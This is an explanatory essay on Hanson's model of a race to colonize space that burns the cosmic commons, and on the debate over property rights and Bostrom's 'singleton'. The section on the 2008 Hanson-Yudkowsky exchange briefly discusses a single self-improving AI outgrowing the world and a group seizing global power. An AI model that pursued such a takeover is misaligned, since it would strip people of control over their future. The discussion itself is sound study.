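# Would competitive space colonization by AIs or posthumans burn the cosmic commons?

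## Hanson's 1998 model of a race to the stars

A commons is a resource that many can use and nobody owns, such as open pasture or a fishery on the high seas. Users tend to deplete it because others can take whatever one user leaves. The cosmic commons is the stars, matter and energy of space while nobody owns them. If humanity's descendants, machines or some other species competed to colonize space, they might use up much of what they found trying to reach the next star first. The economist Robin Hanson modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) and compared it to a wildfire.

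Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims: that competition favours the fastest colonists, that their race would consume a lot of resources, and that only a single world order could prevent a ruinous race. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third. Hanson's paper deals almost entirely with the colonists' speed.

Hanson's 1998 paper is a working paper. In a March 1999 mailing-list post titled *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) gave its status at the planetary science journal *Icarus* as "revise & resubmit", and his own list, *Robin Hanson's Working Papers with Abstracts*, includes it among papers not yet published. Its colonists can be anything that reproduces, so it is not a paper about artificial intelligence. In a companion essay from the same year, *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) pictured the travellers as self-reproducing machine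 intelligences weighing less than a kilogram, but the model does not depend on that.

### The quiet sky

Hanson wanted to explain why we see no aliens. A self-replicating probe builds copies of itself from local material wherever it lands, then sends the copies on. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) traces the idea back at least to the posthumous writings of the mathematician John von Neumann. Because the copies multiply, a wave of probes could cross the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 took the absence of such probes here as evidence that no other technological species had ever arisen in the galaxy. In Kipping's model, waves moving at a tenth of light speed would by now have filled half the universe if they had started more often than about once per million galaxies.

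Astronomers who hoped to find aliens mostly answered this with claims about what advanced societies must be like. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that civilizations which survive their own weapons no longer desire conquest. Michael Papagiannis expected the survivors to have given up material growth for "non-material goals". Hanson thought these were the intuitions of people who did not study society, and in *The Great Filter* he judged them closer to wishful thinking than to explanation. He proposed using economics instead. A comment by Carl Feynman had suggested to him that this might be possible without guessing what aliens want, because if only the fastest colonists remain at the front of an expanding wave, one can infer how the front behaves from what speed requires.

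### Why the first to arrive keeps the star

Hanson's argument applies only if no one can enforce ownership at the frontier. On Earth, a government can sell land to someone who will not use it for ten years, because police will remove squatters in the meantime. Colonists moving at a substantial fraction of light speed are much harder to police, since no force sent after them can travel much faster than they do.

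Hanson (2000), in the thread *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, compared colonists who are hard to police to "sooners", American settlers who entered a territory before its official opening. By the time the police reach the star, the sooners have left for the next one. He likened the problem to price-fixing, where firms all benefit from high prices but each can gain by quietly undercutting the rest. Intelligence and wealth do not help much with that. He allowed that a single colonizing agency could assign property rights and take its time, as long as nobody got out ahead of it.

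Over the largest distances, news of a trespass may never reach home. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal leaving today can only ever reach places within about 16.6 billion light years, measured at present distances. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated that if a civilization spreads from galaxy to galaxy at an average of more than about 0.26 of light speed, signals from most of the volume it finally fills can never reach the home galaxy. Near light speed, that share approaches seven eighths. This cutoff doesn't apply within a galaxy or a bound group of galaxies, where the obstacles to enforcement are delay and the fact that pursuers are no faster than those they pursue.

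### Assumptions

Hanson treats space as nearly empty apart from *oases*, concentrated sources of resources such as star systems. A *seed* is a probe that can land at an oasis, grow a colony and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first at an unclaimed oasis gets it. Colonists' values vary or can mutate, and colonies are free to act on their values and pass them on to the seeds they launch. Hanson also assumes that colonization has been running for many generations, is now far from where it began and has not met a rival wave.

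The model also assumes that technology has stopped improving. This seems odd for a civilization that travels between stars, and readers questioned it. Hanson replied that physics must set limits somewhere and that, at current rates of progress, people should come very close to them within a thousand years, a short time compared with how long a wave takes to cross the cosmos. The model would still hold with some continuing progress if inventors near the centre broadcast their designs outward to everyone. It also does not strictly need light speed as a limit, as long as faster seeds require more resources.

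These assumptions lead to what Hanson calls a selection effect. Some colonists will stay to build cities or study the local planets, and others will hurry on. After enough generations, the descendants of those who hurried will make up the *leading edge*, the outermost front of the wave, regardless of what the first colonists wanted. Everyone else will find the oases ahead already taken.

Biologists have observed a similar sorting in animals. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread across uniform laboratory landscapes, and in some invasions they disrupted the process by which good dispersers collect at the front. After ten generations, the undisturbed invasions had gone 8.9% farther. The review *Living on the Edge* attributes a fourfold increase in the invasion speed of Australia's cane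 toads to longer legs and greater endurance. Heritable variation arises naturally in these animals. It is less certain to arise in engineered colonists, and Finney (2000), in the same mailing-list thread, asked whether their makers could lock in their values.

### Growth from one generation to the next

The core of the model is a single expression for how many offspring one colony manages to deliver to the next stop:

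G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

Here x is the distance a seed flies and v is its speed, so x/v is the flight time. T is the length of a generation, from one landing to the next, so T − x/v is the time a colony spends growing before it launches. R is the resources the colony has left by then after building a launching facility. Finney explained that this meant processed material ready to be built into seeds and launchers, since the raw matter in a star system does not grow. C is the resources needed for one more seed, which rise with the seed's speed and its *hardness*, meaning its ability to survive dust and cosmic rays. Dividing R by C gives N, the number of seeds the colony can launch. A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip, and it increases with distance.

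A lineage's average speed, including stops, is x/T, the distance it covers in a generation divided by the generation's length. In Hanson's model, the leading edge consists of the colonists who maximize x/T while keeping G at 1 or more, because they would die out if G fell below 1.

Competition keeps colonists at the front from averaging more than one surviving seed per generation. If some regularly delivered three, a neighbouring lineage could pull ahead by launching a little earlier or aiming a little farther, losing some of that surplus but still delivering more than one. Other lineages could then overtake it in the same way, until no surplus remained to convert into speed. At a stable leading edge, G equals 1 and N equals A, so deaths between oases cancel the enormous growth at them, and on average one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony.

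Losses on this scale make sturdiness very valuable. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per light year, m, then A grows exponentially with distance, as e^(mx), and halving m reduces A to its square root. On a route where one plain seed in a trillion survives, one in a million would survive if hardening halved the risk. A million hardened seeds would therefore yield as many survivors as a trillion plain ones, so colonists would gain by spending up to a million times the resources on each. Halving the risk again would reduce the number of seeds needed to a thousand.

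### When to leave

The same equations have a less obvious implication for launch dates. The following numbers are illustrative and are not Hanson's. Suppose seeds cruise at half the speed of light and their chance of survival falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 light years. A colony can launch a hundred seeds after 50 years of growth, a million after 100 years, or a hundred million after 200. If it launches N seeds and expects exactly one to survive, the distance flown is 10 × ln N light years.

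| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light years) | Flight time (years) | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 46 | 92 | 0.32c |
| 100 | 1 million | 138 | 276 | 0.37c |
| 200 | 100 million | 184 | 368 | 0.32c |

Colonists who leave after 50 years have too few seeds to risk a long flight, so they must stop often. Those who wait 200 years fly farthest, but the long wait cancels the advantage. Distance depends on ln N, and ln N divided by the waiting time is the colony's average growth rate since landing. That average is about 9% a year for waits of 50 or 200 years and 14% for a wait of 100. Waiting longer helps only while the colony's current growth rate exceeds its average so far. The colony grows at about 18% a year between years 50 and 100, but at less than 5% over the following century.

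Hanson proves in general that, if mortality is constant, colonists at the leading edge do not launch until growth has begun to slow. He tentatively applies this result to the start of our own expansion into space. Economic growth on Earth has so far tended to speed up, and colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave the solar system in earnest until that trend reversed, which could take a long time.

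The table also illustrates how a colony that favors more surviving offspring falls behind the front. If the colony with a million seeds sent them only 100 light years, about 45 would survive instead of one. Its lineage would multiply 45-fold each generation and advance at an average of 0.33c, but after ten thousand years it would be roughly 340 light years behind the lineage that made the longer flights.

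### Behind the front

Most of the colonized volume eventually lies far behind the leading edge, so a theory of what we should see around us has to cover the colonists there. Small accidents of timing make some colonists fall back into regions where others have already landed, and where a seed has only some chance, Q, of finding its target free. Hanson assumes each colony chooses the strategy that maximizes G × Q × U, where U is the value its colonists place on having descendants at the later place and time that strategy leads to. They inherited this valuation from ancestors at the front, so they still value being farther forward.

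As crowding increases, each generation stays longer at its oasis, settles for slower growth and tries to land at a wider range of oasis types. If seed hardness is fixed, seeds become more numerous and slower. On average, each generation falls further behind. Any colonists still at an oasis after the main exodus want to leave as soon as they can, at least if the launch has reduced the growth available to them.

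All of this depends on colonists inheriting their ancestors' haste. Finney objected that evolution no longer constrains colonies that cannot reach the front, so they might do anything. Hanson compared them to people trapped in a submarine on the sea floor, who keep trying to escape because their ancestors lived in situations where trying sometimes worked. The comparison makes it plausible that haste would persist for a while, but it does not show that haste would last through thousands of generations in which it gained nothing.

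Hanson also points out that if mortality is exactly constant, colonists who are indifferent to risk would always rather fly past a crowded region than land in it, so nobody would ever land. The results for the rear of the wave therefore need a death rate that increases during the flight, whereas the calculations on hardness and launch dates assume a constant one.

### What burns

Hanson compares colonization to a fire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever lets a newly landed seed grow quickly into a colony that can launch more seeds. In the 1999 post, he suggested that if seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, a burnt system might have many asteroids left but few comets. The trunks are resources that take too long to exploit, which may include most of a star's light and mass. They remain because using them doesn't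 help a colonist get ahead, and any colonist who stays to use them is no longer at the front.

This is how the model could reconcile a past wave of colonization with an apparently dead sky. Hanson considered the great quantity of unused resources perhaps the most puzzling observation. He cited a survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars in which surrounding matter intercepted less than one percent of each star's light. In a later and much larger search, the Project Hephaistos team examined about five million stars and picked out a few whose excess infrared glow might have come from Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that collect a star's output. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed two of these candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the glow came from background galaxies. So starlight still appears to go unused. But it would also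 go unused if nobody had ever colonized space, and Hanson's model accounts for it only by assuming that large collectors are too slow to return the resources used to build them.

Other predictions could tell the two cases apart. There should be a wall of fresh activity where the front is now, perhaps very far away. Nearby, the kinds of resources that support the fastest growth should be missing, although physics leads astronomers to expect them. Abandoned mines and launchers might lie in their place, along with the remains of seeds that died in flight. The abstract in Hanson's March 1998 announcement of the paper more bluntly predicted "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds". When a reader asked where the artifacts were, Hanson (1998) replied on the same mailing list that the colonists may not have stayed long enough to build visible ones.

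The model also has to leave a few places like the solar system untouched. It does so because each oasis has finite resources, which limit how many extra seeds colonists can launch to make up for a poor chance of finding a free target. This limit guarantees that some oases remain untouched, but perhaps very few. If a colony could launch at most a hundred million seeds, each aimed at a random target, the model would guarantee that only one oasis in a hundred million remained untouched.

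### What the model leaves open

Hanson regarded slower waves as perhaps the model's most serious omission. Colonists with other tastes could follow the first wave and live on what it left behind. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a second wave that started from the same place at less than 79% of the first one's speed would cover less than half the volume. Predictions that ignored it might then hold up reasonably well. Otherwise, later colonists may also use up the resources the first wave left. Hanson later guessed that life probably fills every niche eventually, and that the settlers would come mainly from slower waves rather than from frontier colonists who had changed their minds.

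Hanson also left for future work the possibility of property rights or other coordination among colonies, and any drift in preferences behind the front. Biology gives mixed guidance on this drift. In the simulations of *After the games are over*, slow dispersers took over again long after an invasion had passed, provided that fast dispersal was a disadvantage in crowded conditions. Without that disadvantage, the long-term outcome was less clear. At the front itself, seeds have to cope only with dead matter of varying density. Hanson thought that selection in so simple an environment might strip small seeds of nonessential features that used up resources, including any "memory of human desires".

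The paper does not estimate the waste fraction, the share of all usable resources that a race consumes beyond what coordinated settlement would need, and this fraction cannot be calculated from its equations alone. All but one of a colony's seeds die at the leading edge, but those seeds might use most of a planetary system's material or a negligible part of it. One member of the mailing list thought a cubic-mile boulder would be more than enough material. In October 2000, Hanson was still asking for someone with engineering skills to make first estimates of how fast resources grow at an oasis, how many resources it takes to make seeds of a given speed and hardness, and how many seeds die on the way. Those estimates would give only the resources the race consumes. Calculating the waste fraction also requires a figure for everything usable at an oasis, including the slow-growing resources that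 the racers pass over.

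## Property rights or a world government: the debate from 1998 to 2014

The Extropians were a loose online group of techno-optimists, most of them libertarians, who discussed life extension, artificial intelligence and space settlement in the 1990s. Hanson belonged to their mailing list, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and two programmers interested in cryptography, Hal Finney and Wei Dai. After Hanson announced his paper there in March 1998, Dai looked for ways colonists could enforce property rights among themselves.

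### Policing by neighbours

Hanson had pointed out that police coming from behind could hardly catch colonists who were moving at top speed. Dai agreed and proposed that other colonists in the same area do the policing. Hanson answered that property rights, if they had any effect, would slow the wave below its fastest sustainable speed. Violators could then pull ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

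In the model, colonists who exceed the sustainable speed deliver fewer than one surviving seed per generation, so a fleet of pursuers travelling at that speed shrinks at every stop. Suppose, for illustration, that the pursuers gain ten light years per generation but lose half their number. To close a hundred-light-year lead, they would have to start with about a thousand times the force they needed on arrival. By then the violators' seeds would have been flying for years toward unknown destinations.

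Dai also suggested that other colonists could stigmatize violators by attacking their descendants wherever they met them. Hanson replied that colonists would have to treat every probe as an outlaw unless it could prove its ancestry at legitimate oases, and that violators who stayed ahead of the law-abiding wave might not care. Stigma would hurt only the lineages that fell back, so it would not slow those at the leading edge, where selection takes place.

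Dai's third idea was to allocate property rights before anyone left the home planet. If the rights were perfectly enforceable, each colonist could settle its share at its own pace. If they were not, Dai expected the outcome to depend heavily on exactly which rights colonists could enforce. Hanson had not modelled either case. He could predict behaviour from selection alone if there were no property rights, but with them it would depend on the colonists' values, which he did not know how to predict. Nobody had a model of coordinated settlement, which is a further obstacle to calculating the waste fraction.

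Dai then suggested that if colonists across a large part of the front shared an ancestry, they might respect each other's claims, and violations would occur only where these regions of shared ancestry met. Hanson granted that this could help within a region but thought each region would still fear falling behind its neighbours. Dai replied that this fear should matter only at the borders, so regions would concentrate their resources there and might leave their interiors relatively untouched. He thought this could even explain why we see no sign of a colonization wave. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model.

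Neither of them did, but simple geometry gives a first idea. Suppose colonization spreads from a single home, and one cone-shaped region, 90 degrees across, respects property rights and advances a little more slowly than its surroundings. Its neighbours can spread sideways in front of it and cut it off from unclaimed space. If they are 10% faster, they will enclose the region when its front is about 5.5 times as far from home as when it began to lag. If they are 1% faster, the front will get about 250 times as far. In the second case, the front of a region that began to lag a thousand light years from home would advance by more than the width of the Milky Way before its neighbours enclosed it. So Dai's quiet interiors could last a very long time if respecting property rights slows a region only slightly, but Hanson's doubt is justified if it slows the region a lot.

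Others on the list were more interested in why the sky looks empty. One member asked why, if advanced beings had come this way, they had not put out the stars or at least left other kinds of replicators living among the remains. Hanson answered that the pioneers might not have stayed long enough to build anything visible. Another member accepted this but expected some of the pioneers' descendants to mutate into squatters, and other squatters to follow them. Hanson called this plausible, though he had not modelled it and was unsure how much they would mutate. Like slower waves, squatters would weaken his explanation of the quiet sky, but they would also reduce the waste.

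### Bostrom's singleton

In November 1998 Bostrom was trying to define the *singleton*, a term he had introduced. He told the list that a singleton might have one mind or contain many independent ones, and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency. He gave Hanson's colonization race as an example of a future incompatible with a singleton, because it would be "globally wasteful". The concept did not specify what the efficiency was for, so a singleton's goal could simply be to let humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without coercion.

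Peter McCluskey, another member, thought "noncoercive world government" was a fitting name for this, and that the name sounded odd because Bostrom wanted things that were hard to combine. Bostrom replied that freedom from coercion did not mean getting everything one wanted. He said that if people were uploads (minds copied from brains into computers), a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob each other, or to stop others from joining a community by choice.

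Hanson thought Bostrom was describing what economists call *Pareto optimality*, a state in which no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In that state, one could describe the whole system as optimizing something rather than as a set of agents in conflict.

This translation makes it harder to claim that the race is wasteful. People who have not yet left home might all prefer an agreement to settle the stars slowly. But colonists who valued only speed would lose from such an agreement, so a race among them could be Pareto optimal. Whether the race is inefficient therefore depends on whose preferences count, and selection changes those preferences as colonization proceeds.

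Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, later defined a singleton more by power than by efficiency. It is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine might qualify. So might a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another, if it coordinated behaviour well enough.

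That last example is close to Dai's proposal to stigmatize violators. If such a stigma worked everywhere, Bostrom could call the result a singleton, even though nobody would be governing in the ordinary sense. Property rights and a singleton are therefore not entirely separate options.

Bostrom's note lists the colonization race among the problems a singleton would solve, and credits Hanson with a model predicting that the race would happen without a singleton. Hanson's paper assumes only that nobody enforces ownership at the frontier, which leaves open whether several independent powers could enforce it together.

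### The argument from evolution

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gave the fullest case that only a singleton would do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition among future minds may favour ones that lack consciousness, or that do nothing for its own sake.
2. If so, those minds will eventually displace the others or take most of the resources.
3. Nobody can reliably keep such minds from arising.
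4. The remaining remedy is to change what competition rewards.
5. A power that does this only within its own territory will lose to rivals that do not.
6. Therefore only a singleton can prevent the loss.

To support the opening premise, Bostrom imagined uploads who save money by letting specialized software take over their arithmetic, then their language and finally their decisions. The result might be a rich, technically advanced society in which nobody was conscious. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on repetitive drudgery. He did not claim that either was likely, and saw no strong reason to think that evolution would or would not lead there by default. Earth's long record of progress offers little reassurance, because even if life usually fails, observers will find themselves only on planets where it succeeded.

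Hanson's colonization race bears on the second premise. Bostrom used *eudaemonic* for minds that keep consciousness and worthwhile pursuits. Strict property rights might protect what such minds already owned, but more efficient colonists would reach the unclaimed stars first. Bostrom considered this a disaster even if the eudaemonic population never shrank, because it would lose the chance to use those resources.

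On the third premise, Bostrom accepted that error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate copying mistakes. But new characters can also emerge when minds learn, enhance themselves or exchange modules, and he was sure that some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could. The remaining option was to change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. He did not expect a free market to do this unaided, because property rights might fail, values might drift over time, and each person who wanted eudaemonic life to continue would be tempted to let others pay for it.

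The argument's weak point is its claim that a local power must lose. A community with good defences could survive next to more productive neighbours without matching their growth. Bostrom considered a war in which agents bind themselves permanently to alliances, and thought that eudaemonic members of the winning side might become permanently secure. He regarded this as a wasteful, roundabout way to reach a singleton. But a war could also end in a standoff between several well-defended powers, and he gave no argument against that possibility.

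A power that can defend its own territory still loses unclaimed stars to whoever reaches them first. The colonization race therefore supports Bostrom's conclusion better than his general argument about evolution does, but only if the racers would use those stars for little of value and eudaemonic colonists could not travel just as fast.

A singleton would also face the problem that had defeated Dai's police. In a footnote, Bostrom suggested giving all colonizers a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law requiring them to pass that desire on to their descendants. Verification standards would rise as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone colonization until it had the necessary technology.

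In an endless expansion, the expected number of defections stays finite only if the chance that each new colony defects falls fast enough. In a wave expanding at constant speed, the number of new colonies per year grows with the square of the elapsed time, so the chance per colony would have to fall faster than the inverse cube of that time. In the finite region that probes can reach, a constant chance would also be acceptable if it were small enough, but a single defector that got ahead of the others could be hard to catch.

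If this technique worked, independent powers could use it too. They could divide the stars by treaty and build all their probes to respect the division. This would add enforcement to Dai's idea of allocating rights before departure. Every power capable of launching probes would have to join and be able to inspect the others' probes. An arrangement that effective might itself be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. In that case, the claim that only a singleton can prevent the race would mean little more than that only successful coordination can prevent it, which nobody had disputed.

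### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

By 2008 the race to colonize space had become an argument for seizing power. That autumn Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, described how a government or an idealistic group with a lead in brain emulation might use that lead to create a singleton, knowing that a very likely alternative was "burning the cosmic commons".

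Hanson quoted this in a post called *Total Tech Wars* and objected to the attitude behind it. He argued that every new technology has winners and losers, so people can frame any of these conflicts as a war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. Most conflicts already take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely do others much harm, and he preferred to rely on those systems.

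Yudkowsky replied the next day with *Singletons Rule OK* (2008). He thought a future without a singleton was the obviously abhorrent one. He argued that agents able to attack each other would spend huge resources on defence and deterrence. They would also race to burn the cosmic commons if there were no central system of property rights "for selling off the universe to the highest bidder", and most would degenerate into frontier replicators. He also wanted some way to stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a private star system.

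He accepted alternatives to rule by one AI. If no AI could pull far enough ahead, he would have uploads set up a constitutional operating system under majority control, so that their descendants would not have to join the race. The condition he thought necessary was "if not a singleton, the existence of certain stable global properties". This is weaker than the post's title suggests, and a treaty or a shared legal code could satisfy it.

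Hanson's replies did not address the colonization race. He agreed it was "not obvious that we would not want a singleton" if people could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war that creating one might require. A project that announced that it intended to take over the world could provoke serious conflict, especially if it had underestimated everyone else's ability to respond. He said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions about how suddenly an AI could gain power. In this exchange, they disagreed mainly about how likely a sudden takeover was and how dangerous it was to plan for one.

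Yudkowsky and Hanson also differed over how bad it would be if competition changed what people value. Yudkowsky thought that a future in which few agents shared one's values would contain very little of value. Hanson expected values to keep changing. He gave the example of emulated people who are only mildly upset at dying because many recent copies of them live on, and he did not find this terrible. On Yudkowsky's view, most of what selection produces at the frontier would count as a loss, while on Hanson's that would depend on what the colonists were like.

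One reader proposed that neighbours could deal with a torturer by aiming star-powered lasers at him. Another answered that evolved replicators would not punish those who abuse the helpless, because punishers would have fewer offspring. The first replied that punishers could seize some of the offender's resources. That might make it worthwhile to police settled systems, but at the frontier the offender may have used up the best resources and left before anyone arrives.

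The same reader doubted that frontier replicators would have time to evolve, because it would take few doublings to colonize every star within reach. For 10²² stars, about 73 would suffice. But this assumes that the number of colonies doubles each generation, whereas at the front in Hanson's model each colony produces on average only one surviving seed. The number of generations then depends on how far the seeds fly between stops. If they flew 100 light years at a time, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would take a thousand generations. There would be far fewer generations for selection to act on if most probes flew directly from home to their final targets.

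Another commenter argued that moral uncertainty favors a singleton, because it can dissolve itself if people change their minds, whereas nobody can recall a wave of replicators. This is a good reason to delay the first launch. It supports a singleton only if the singleton remains willing to step down, and in his 2005 note Bostrom considered it possible that surveillance and mind control would make one permanent.

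### Reasons to distrust a singleton

Hanson set out his doubts about global authority in *World Government*, an Overcoming Bias post from around 2010. He thought it quite likely that the world would soon try a stronger world government. Such a government would face no outside threats, so it could stay in power even if it did harm, and would have little interest in improving.

He also expected it to suffer more than other organizations from what he called "empire bias", and to promise more than it could deliver. A commenter on the post offered some evidence that large governments perform badly. The commenter argued that larger countries should be more efficient because they have larger integrated markets, but overall they are not, so their governments must be wasting the advantage. This is suggestive at best, since large countries differ from small ones in many other ways.

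A world government would also lack the loyalty that nations gain from facing a common enemy, and would probably underestimate local complaints. Hanson thought the experiment would probably end badly and many people would swear never to repeat it. He advised supporters of world government to improve methods of governing first, because a later, better attempt would be more likely to last. So a badly timed attempt could leave people less willing to coordinate when the first starships were ready.

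Bostrom shared much of this concern. He warned in a 2005 note that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. Today a failing state may lose ground to its competitors, its citizens can leave, and it can copy its neighbours' successes. A singleton would have no neighbours, so a good one might maintain a variety of societies within itself. Bostrom still thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually.

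The LessWrong essay *Singleton* proposed studying history to estimate how likely a permanent global tyranny would be. It tentatively judged that dictatorships are not very stable, but cautioned that past ones had rivals and lacked modern surveillance. Isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan might be better guides. The most useful comparison would be a large, isolated and recent democracy, but there is no example of one.

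In the comments, one participant noted that many countries manage their forests well while international fisheries are severely overfished, and took this as evidence in favor of a global authority. Another replied that a government can divide a forest into plots and hold each logging company responsible for its own, whereas fisheries need quotas, which even a single government finds hard to enforce. Star systems are like forests in that they stay roughly in place and colonists could divide them in advance. The hard part is policing the boundaries, so an authority that prevented a race might need to do little except control launches. A third commenter imagined roughly this kind of body, without sovereignty and limited to a few grave dangers, and pointed to the medieval Church, which collected tithes across Europe while European states fought each other.

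Few of these writers examined Hanson's model. *Singletons Rule OK* cites the 1998 paper to support one clause, and LessWrong's summary of the post in *[SEQ RERUN] Singletons Rule OK* mentions competition for resources, defence and deterrence but not colonization.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to the subject by discussing worlds where several powers remain after advanced AI arrives. He listed the settlement of space at a globally optimal pace among the benefits of a treaty, but each party might fear that the others would cheat. Under the definition in the EA Forum entry on singletons, which cites the book, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as one. Hanson responded to the book that year in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, listed on the wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which returned to the question of how suddenly one AI could overtake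 the rest.

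## Can colonists race and still save something? Essays and calculations from 2008 on

Even if nobody can stop a race, the racers might leave something behind or use up less than Hanson's comparison with a wildfire suggests. Hanson took up the first possibility in 2008 in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter about how humanity's descendants might live in a million years. He kept the main result of his 1998 model, that the fastest colonists end up at the front, and added an account of when people could still prevent the race and who might live behind the front.

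### The crucial era

Hanson thought coordination would have to succeed during a "crucial era", which begins when competitive interstellar travel first becomes possible. While the economy at home is growing or innovating quickly, people there can send richer and better-equipped ships after rogue colonists. Once growth slows, later ships are hardly better than earlier ones, and colonists with a long lead can ignore threats and rewards from home. After enough colonists with varied enough personalities have left, nobody can stop the competition.

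How long the era lasts depends partly on distance. On a trip of length L, a ship that leaves d years late at speed v₂ overtakes a slower one travelling at v₁ if L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) is greater than d. Sandberg (2018) calculated in *Space races* that over a billion light years, a gain of one billionth of light speed is worth waiting a year for. Over ten light years, the gain would have to be nearly a tenth of light speed. So a government could still overtake rogue probes bound for distant galaxies long after it was too late to catch those bound for nearby stars.

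Hanson's 1998 model implies that colonists would wait for growth at home to slow. If so, most would start leaving just as people at home were losing the power to punish them for it.

### Who lives behind the front

If colonists put everything into the chase, they would leave mostly wreckage and empty colonies. Hanson now argued that diverting a tiny share of resources would change this completely. A launch may not use up quite all of a colony's capital, and the colonists who remain may stop chasing the front and develop their own oasis. If a few of them stayed at every oasis, the whole region would soon be well developed. If they stayed at only a few oases, this would take a little longer, because they would first have to grow and then send seeds to the deserted oases around them.

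Selection at the front works only weakly against leaving colonists behind, since a lineage that occasionally diverts a very small share of its resources hardly slows down. Hanson therefore thought that what colonists who stayed put did with their oases would be somewhat arbitrary, depending on details of how colonists encode and pass on their behaviour, which nobody can predict now. But these settlers would all descend from lineages that had once been at the front, and those that stopped earliest could claim the most deserted oases.

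This substantially changes the wildfire picture of colonization. Colonists who stay put, like the squatters discussed on the Extropian list, would reduce the waste but make the quiet sky harder to explain. Hanson suggested that powerful weapons might have driven such colonists into hiding.

Staying put is worthwhile only if settlers can keep what they develop. Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it. Part of the reason is that invaders cannot count on anyone at the destination to help them slow down. As *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out, they must therefore carry their own braking fuel and burn more fuel to accelerate it.

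In 2026 Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, drew on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge and reached a similar view of wars between galaxies. A defender can push a fast projectile off course with far less energy than the attacker used to launch it. Lasers are harder to defend against because they arrive without warning and could destroy planets or collectors built around a star. To protect against them, Wiblin proposes scattering people among billions of moving habitats, which would use energy somewhat less efficiently. Hanson also allowed that weapons might destroy an oasis with few resources even if they could not capture it.

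Hanson thought there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He called this future his "best-guess description" of another part of spacetime, and declined to praise it or warn against it. Whether it repelled him would depend on the realistic alternatives. He expected frontier colonists to have hard lives with few luxuries, but thought they could still find value and happiness in those lives.

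### Racing first and building later

Hanson's stay-put colonists are left over from imperfect launches, but colonists could also plan from the beginning to stop. According to a 2012 argument, colonists who want to fill star systems with people who have good lives would be almost exactly as competitive as "locusts", colonists who value only expanding as fast as possible. If both groups set out at about the same time, the first could travel like locusts until it reached the most distant galaxies and only then begin to build.

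The case depends on such a plan weighing very little. Any probe that can navigate, mine and manufacture must carry a vast amount of data, and instructions about what to do after the race might add a billionth to it. Since the data would be a small part of the probe, the instructions might reduce its speed by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the probe would fall 0.01 light years behind and arrive about four days late. Later figures for data storage support this. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimated that a gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros, could hold 5 × 10²² bits. An exabyte would fit in less than a fifth of a milligram.

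In an endless universe, even this penalty would eventually be fatal, because the faster group would surround the slower one. But the expansion of space limits the region that probes launched now could ever reach to some billions of light years. Over that distance, a lag of one part in a trillion is too small to matter, and differences in luck along the way would have a much larger effect.

Colonists who planned to stop would still burn some of the commons. Early on, a little extra speed could win them many more stars, so they would burn resources for it just as locusts would. As the reachable universe filled up, they would have less left to win and could cut back well before the end. Locusts would have no reason to cut back, and might dismantle whole clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations helped the front move very slightly faster. If the two groups split the stars evenly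 and the colonists who planned to stop wasted none of their share, the outcome could be half as good as if those colonists had owned everything.

Hanson accepted the logic but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The colonists would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and stop only when an oasis was too far behind the front to make much difference. One answer is that designers can program patience into a probe instead of finding patient humans, though they would still have to get the timing right. In Hanson's chapter, colonists who fall behind by bad luck sometimes catch up again, so lineages that give up too easily lose ground.

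The instructions also have to stay intact during the trip. Error correction should keep digital colonists from mutating as much as animals do. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) presents the opposite view, that designers have no motive to build a perfect copier. On this view, rational design leads to inaccurate copiers, whose descendants deteriorate until colonization stops. But people who care about what happens after the race do have a motive to spend resources on accuracy, and deteriorating machinery would stop locusts too.

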